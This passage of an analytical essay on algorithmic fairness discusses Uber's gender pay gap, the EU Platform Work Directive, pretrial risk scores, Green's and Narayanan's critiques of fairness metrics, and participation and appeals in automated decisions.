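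Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept the figures but not the conclusion. In *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of their textbook, they point out that the gap in participation, a factor of 2.7, was far larger than the gap in pay. Women may have left because passengers harassed them, but the study looked for discrimination by passengers only in cancelled rides. Passengers may also give women lower ratings for driving aggressively, and the software may favour men by rewarding speed without allowing for the risk of accidents. As for location, unsafe streets and unequal access to housing burden women more, and Uber turns that burden into lower pay. Kong also uses the case to show how an ordinary business process can keep an old inequality going.

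These are plausible explanations, but the study doesn't show how much harassment contributed to women leaving. Barocas and colleagues suggest remedies that make sense either way. Uber could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach newcomers what experienced drivers know.

Suppose Uber did enough of this to close the earnings gap between men and women. A woman whose passenger makes sexual remarks might still keep quiet until the end of the trip, because a bad rating could contribute to her losing the account. Cook and colleagues would have no gap to explain. Barocas and colleagues could still call the harassment discrimination, although they discuss it as a possible cause of lower earnings. On a relational account, the harassment is wrong even if she earns as much as any man, because the passenger can mistreat her and then punish her for objecting.

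The relational account also covers men who drive for Uber, because the company can change their pay or close their accounts too. A comparison by gender won't reveal this. But the relational account gives less reason to object to some of the pay gap between men and women. If streets were equally safe and some women preferred to drive near home, they might earn less without being anyone's inferiors.

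### What the Platform Work Directive changes

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers companies that use automated systems to organize work through an app or website. Most of its rules on software protect self-employed people as well as employees.

A platform must tell workers what it monitors, which factors its automated decisions depend on and how much each counts. It may not process data about their emotional state or their private conversations, collect data while they are off duty, or try to predict whether they will join a union. Only a human may suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If it has violated her rights, it must correct the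 decision or compensate her.

Anderson's four remedies help to show how far this goes.

| Remedy | What the directive provides | What remains in the platform's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Workers can take their data with them, including ratings | Rival platforms can ignore the ratings |
| Rule of law | Published factors, written reasons and a review | The platform writes the rules and reviews its own decisions |
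| Rights | Limits on what it may monitor | The price of each job, within national law |
| Voice | Consultation with employees' representatives about new systems | The final decision |

Requiring a human to decide is less important than it sounds, because the bosses Anderson describes as dictators are all human, and a manager can approve whatever the software recommends. To prevent this, the directive requires that the people who oversee the software have the training and authority to overrule it, and it protects them from dismissal if they do. Workers can also go to court to enforce their rights under the directive.

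Suppose a platform gives its best-paid jobs only to couriers who accept 90% of offers. It publishes the rule, applies it correctly and explains it to a courier whose rate has fallen to 85% because her father was ill. A manager reviews the case and upholds the decision. The platform may have done everything the directive requires. The courier is better off for knowing why she is earning less, but she has no say in whether the rule is reasonable. If she counts as self-employed, she may not even have a representative whom the platform must consult.

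The directive also does not cover a warehouse or call centre that manages its own staff with similar software. Those workers have to rely on ordinary employment law and general data protection law, which restricts important decisions made by software alone. The OECD reports that European policymakers are debating whether to extend protection.

Muldoon and Raekstad favour worker-owned platforms. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has its own software to assign orders and calculate routes. A co-operative's members could vote to abolish the 90% rule, or to exempt people with a sick parent. But rivals that pay less may drive co-operatives out of business, and managers may come to dominate members who don't take part in decisions. Cowen adds that worker-owned firms sometimes monitor people more closely, because colleagues who share the profits watch one another. Members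 who dislike the monitoring can at least propose to end it, though they may lose the vote.

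## Is the algorithm the right thing to judge as fair or unfair?

The platform correctly applied its 90% rule to the courier whose acceptance rate fell while her father was ill. Her complaint was about the rule, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped her. Fish and Stark's hiring game is a similar case, since the same offer from the same software could trap a candidate or leave her free to refuse, depending on what people in the market believed.

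Similarly, after Kentucky's courts introduced a pretrial risk score, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a study by Megan Stevenson that traced the difference to the judges. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while those in racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

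Suppose a rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and a city has 50 of each. If the release rate rises by 10 percentage points for everyone in the county and by 2 for everyone in the city, it rises by about 7 points for white defendants overall and about 3 for Black defendants. The score could work identically in both places, so testing it would not reveal the gap.

### Widening the method

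Ben Green, who had earlier objected with Lily Hu to the phrase "impossibility of fairness", wants to keep algorithmic fairness as a goal but change how people pursue it. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness", because it examines a single decision and takes everything around it as given. Some who take this approach choose one metric, usually calibration, and defend the decision as a fair contest, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. Others measure the trade-offs between metrics as precisely as they can and ask society to strike a balance.

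Green's objection is easiest to see with a tool that makes no mistakes. Such a tool would satisfy calibration and every test of error rates, including equalized odds. But Green thinks discrimination and poverty have made Black Americans more likely to commit crimes, apart from any bias in arrest records. A court using a perfect tool would therefore still jail a larger share of Black defendants. In effect, the court would punish Black neighbourhoods for conditions that other people had imposed on them.

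His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", begins with two questions. Does the difference between the groups reflect a social hierarchy, and does the decision make that hierarchy worse? If the answer to both is no, Green is content with the usual metrics. Otherwise, reformers should look for ways to change what happens before and after the decision, and only then ask whether software would help. His "relational response", which draws on Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, deals with what comes before. His "structural response", which draws on Fishkin, deals with what comes after. For pretrial detention, they look like this:

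| | Relational response | Structural response |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Weaken the link between race and risk | Weaken the link between risk and jail |
| Reforms | Better access to education, welfare and affordable housing; repealing laws that made crimes of minorities' behaviour | Detaining fewer people; offering support to those at high risk |
| Possible uses of software | Clearing old criminal records automatically | Finding people who would benefit from support |

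In university admissions, the same approach would mean narrowing the racial gap in schooling and creating more ways to live well without a degree.

Green presents these reforms as an escape from the conflict between metrics. If the relational response succeeds completely, it removes the conflict, because calibration and equal error rates are compatible when the groups have the same base rate. If it succeeds partially, it only reduces the conflict. In the loan example, half of the first group and a fifth of the second were qualified, and 89% of approved borrowers repaid in the first group compared with 67% in the second. If better schools and jobs doubled the share of the second group that was qualified to 40%, the repayment rate among its approved borrowers would rise to 84%. It would reach the first group's 89% only if that share rose to 50%.

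The structural response leaves the conflict in place but changes the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a court responded to a high score with help instead of jail. A defendant wrongly rated high-risk would get help he didn't need, and one wrongly rated low-risk would miss out. COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of the white defendants who were later rearrested and to 28% of the Black ones, so the scores that ProPublica criticized would be worse for white defendants under this policy. They could still complain about unequal error rates, though with much less at stake. "Escape" is therefore too strong a word for what Green offers, but lowering the stakes is a substantial benefit.

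He also compares the conflict to a dilemma Anderson found in luck egalitarianism, whose followers must either blame people for their misfortune or express contempt in helping them. The comparison is loose, because a lender can equalize its error rates without feeling contempt for anyone, but the reforms don't depend on the comparison.

A more serious difficulty is that a judge who has to decide about a defendant today can't wait for reforms such as better schools. Green accepts that many of his reforms will be out of reach for years, and suggests that reformers choose those that are desirable, likely to work and politically achievable. But he says little about what score the judge should see in the meantime, which is the question Zhang tried to answer.

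### Judging the whole organization

Narayanan goes further than Green. He wrote the field's standard textbook with Barocas and Hardt, an experience he calls "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He argues that people who ask whether an algorithm is fair may be asking about its statistical properties or about the whole system that makes the decision. The statistical properties reveal little about what happens to anyone, and studying the algorithm can't show whether the whole system is fair. He says people who debate fair algorithms make a category error when they treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

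He would rather ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies". He uses "bureaucracy" to mean any organization, public or private, in which senior people set policies and others apply them to particular cases. Software can take over some of the work at both levels.

Hiring tools are his best example. Their makers advertise that the tools have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no maker that has let independent auditors test whether its tool predicts how well people do the job. When journalists tested Retorio, which scores applicants from videos, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that scored applicants at random would pass an audit for racial bias, since its error rates would be about the same for every race.

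Narayanan thinks such a tool would still do harm, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will get a good result. Employers use these tools mainly to hire shop and call-centre workers, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. An audit of one tool can't detect this difference, because the engineers aren't in its data. Although Narayanan doesn't rely on Anderson here, his complaint fits her theory well, because employers give low-paid applicants treatment they would hesitate to give professionals.

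He finds few cases in which correcting a biased algorithm solved the problem. Sometimes the institution itself is failing, as with employers who don't know how to pick good staff. In other cases, people have no way to challenge a decision. Dutch authorities used an automated system to look for welfare fraud in the 2010s, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Other cases involve political disagreement. In 2016, Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers this unjust because the company's method perpetuated the effects of past segregation. But he doubts that scholars can settle how much of that history Amazon must make up for. He thinks this should be decided through democratic politics,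 and that researchers who care about the answer should try to change public opinion instead of presenting redistribution as a technical correction.

He is right that a metric can't determine how much a company owes, and that reforms without public support tend to provoke resistance. But a relational egalitarian can't leave everything to public opinion, because majorities have often voted to keep other people beneath them. Many white Southerners resisted *Brown v. Board of Education*, but their resistance doesn't count against the decision.

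Organ transplants are another case where Narayanan and Anderson can both insist on judging the whole organization and still disagree about what it should do. Narayanan observes that algorithms for allocating organs are now designed mainly to save lives or years of life, at the expense of other values, such as the idea that a patient with a genetic disease deserves an organ more than one whose habits ruined his own. Anderson wants doctors to ignore that idea, so she would favor the algorithms on this point. But she would share Narayanan's objection that the change happened with little public awareness or debate.

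### Metrics as warning signs

Narayanan would keep fairness metrics, but he repeats the view he took with Barocas and Hardt that they are at best diagnostics. Unequal error rates may be a sign that the whole system discriminates, but nobody should treat equal rates as a condition to satisfy.

The successes he lists are the best evidence for this modest defence. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and British police changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He adds that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. But in these cases, as with Amazon's delivery map, the public had something definite to scrutinize because somebody had compared groups.

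A metric is more useful as a warning sign when it shows a gap than when it doesn't. A gap gives investigators a reason to look for its cause, which may be innocent. The absence of a gap proves very little, as the example of the firm that offered everyone $6 an hour shows. Treating the metric as a target also tempts employers to close gaps by making the better-off group worse off.

Many of the failures blamed on metrics come from applying them to the algorithm alone instead of the whole decision process. The hiring firm's software passed the test for statistical parity while its directors recruited mostly from one group on personal recommendation. Applying the same test to everyone the firm hired would have exposed what the directors were doing. Likewise, Stevenson found the gap in Kentucky by comparing release rates, which depend on the judges as well as the score.

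This suggests that "category error" overstates Narayanan's point. Error rates can be evidence about whether an organization treats people fairly, even though they are not what makes its treatment fair. The mistake is to look only at error rates. Even a broad comparison between groups will also miss a wrong that an organization does to everyone.

### A lottery for too few homes

Zhang (2022) gives an example of this last kind. Los Angeles County had more homeless people than homes for them, and used an algorithm based on costs and benefits to decide who would get one. People might call the algorithm unfair and ask for a lottery instead. Zhang replies that a lottery wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone who lost would still be homeless.

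If 1,000 people apply for 200 homes, a lottery gives each of them a 20% chance regardless of race or need, so on average it satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. But Anderson counts shelter among the basic capabilities that a society must guarantee to everyone, and the lottery still leaves 800 people without a home. Zhang concludes that the remedy is to end the shortage.

The conclusion is right, but the county must still choose 200 people tonight. Anderson's idea of justification gives some guidance. A man who will probably die if he stays outdoors can reasonably object to a lottery. A healthier applicant would find it harder to object to a rule that gives priority to the people in the most danger. A rule that favoured whoever cost the public most in hospital and police bills would be harder to defend, since it would treat some people's suffering as less important because it cost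 the public less.

Choosing by need also has a drawback, because applicants have to tell officials about illness, addiction or violence. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, discusses this as the "paradox of exposure", in which the people with most to gain from being counted are also most endangered by it. A simple rule that requires few personal details may therefore be better than a more accurate one.

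Spending money on housing instead of a better model may also house more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by expanding a programme than by improving its predictions. Suppose the county has $10 million and each place costs $20,000, enough for 500 places. Its present method gives 60% of them, or 300, to people in the most danger. A better model would raise that share to 64% but cost $1 million, leaving enough for 450 places. The county would then house 288 people in the most danger, 12 fewer than before, and 50 fewer people overall. To house more of the people in the most danger, the model would have to raise their share above two-thirds.

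### Reasons, appeals and a say

Most decisions are not about a shortage that money could end, and agencies will keep using software to make them. Naudts asks what would stop the people who control such systems from dominating everyone else. He relies mainly on Iris Marion Young, whose view of domination draws on Pettit's. On that view, a company that can change the rules of an online service whenever it likes dominates its users even if it does not change them.

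Naudts also considers people whom only the software treats as a group. For example, a bank might cut the credit of customers who shop late at night. Late-night shoppers don't face contempt in the rest of their lives, so he wouldn't call them oppressed, a word he keeps for groups that society disadvantages in lasting ways. But they may have no way to question the category or the bank's use of it, and he thinks they deserve protection too. A list of sensitive features such as race and gender won't cover them, because nobody can list in advance every category that software might create.

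His proposals are easier to judge in a particular case. Suppose a welfare agency's software accuses a mother of fraud because her childcare receipts carry the nursery's old name.

- The agency would have to publish who chose the system's aims and data, and who answers for its decisions.
- She could contest the accusation. To make this worth anything, the agency should tell her about the receipts before it stops her money, and an official should be able to drop the case.
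- Parents who receive benefits would help decide what counts as suspicious, through organizations that have the time and knowledge to do it. Naudts doesn't expect each person to study every system that affects her.
- Everyone involved would have to accept that the answer might be not to build the system.

The European rules for platform work already require written reasons and a review when a platform closes a worker's account. But they let the company decide what the system should aim for, which is the decision where giving workers a say would matter most.

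Kong also makes proposals for the people who build AI models. For example, YouTube could invite gay and transgender video makers to help label which videos are suitable for everyone, and show users how it flags the rest. Her example of participation on a larger scale is Masakhane, a project to improve machine translation for African languages. More than 400 people from at least 20 countries have collected, labelled and evaluated its data, and they shape its decisions instead of following an outside company's plan. Kong values this participation both because it may produce better data and because it gives people a share of authority they would otherwise lack.

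Both authors warn that organizations can fake participation. A firm may collect people's views, ignore them, then announce that it has consulted everyone. Kong adds that no single member can speak for a community, and that people must be free to stay out. Organizations may ignore even real expertise. In 2021, Birhane and other researchers warned about harmful content in data used to train AI. The makers of a later dataset, LAION-5B, withdrew it only in 2023, after new reports of a similar kind.

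There is little evidence that such measures lead to better decisions. Naudts makes a theoretical argument but reports no trial. Masakhane's size shows that many people are willing to take part, but not how its results compare with an ordinary project's. Kong also cites a study of a method that helps developers imagine how a system could harm different people before they build it. The developers said they noticed harms they would otherwise have missed, but this doesn't show whether they then built safer systems.

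Human review can also fail to improve accuracy. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it. But judges often override a score for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as a defendant's youth, which may make him less to blame. Counting correct predictions doesn't measure the value of those decisions.

Software might one day handle some appeals. Narayanan imagines a "street-level algorithm" that explains its decisions, corrects its records when someone sends proof, and passes unusual cases to a person. He wrote in August 2025 that such systems were not close. If a good one existed, the mother might well prefer an answer in five minutes to a hearing in five months. Anderson's theory doesn't forbid this, as long as officials remain answerable for the rules the software applies and the mother can reach one of them when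 the problem is the rules themselves.

### What is left to measure

Engineers may object that all this leaves them with nothing to do, because they can't calculate whether an agency respects people the way they can calculate an error rate. A vague standard may also suit a bad employer, who can claim to respect his staff more easily than he can hide a gap in their pay.

Part of the answer is that researchers have measured few of the things that matter about these systems. For example, courts must decide how dangerous a defendant has to be before they jail him, but most studies of risk scores leave that question to judges or to society. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify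 it, and that no existing tool can identify people that dangerous.

Such a survey can't settle the matter by itself, because respondents weigh their own safety against their own freedom, whereas a court takes one person's freedom to protect someone else. But the survey gives judges and defendants something definite to argue about, which a comparison of error rates between races does not.

Engineers can also test how people use a system before an agency adopts it. Green recommends experiments on how officials respond to a tool's advice. Such an experiment might have shown Kentucky beforehand that judges in different counties would respond differently. The journalists' bookshelf test needed little more than video editing.

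Measuring how well appeals work also requires knowing what share of wrongful decisions they correct. Suppose two agencies each wrongly stop the benefits of 100 people. At the first, 60 people appeal and 45 win. At the second, 10 appeal and 9 win. The second agency has a higher success rate on appeal, 90% compared with 75%, but it has corrected only 9 of its mistakes, while the first has corrected 45. Estimating the share corrected would require someone independent to check a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody challenged.

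Narayanan would like to know what appeals and other human involvement cost, but he has seen few attempts to measure this. A slightly more accurate model may be a worse choice if nobody can explain its decisions and every appeal takes twice as long. It would also help to know why so few people appeal at the second agency, which would require asking them. They may not know that they can, or they may fear retaliation from the agency.
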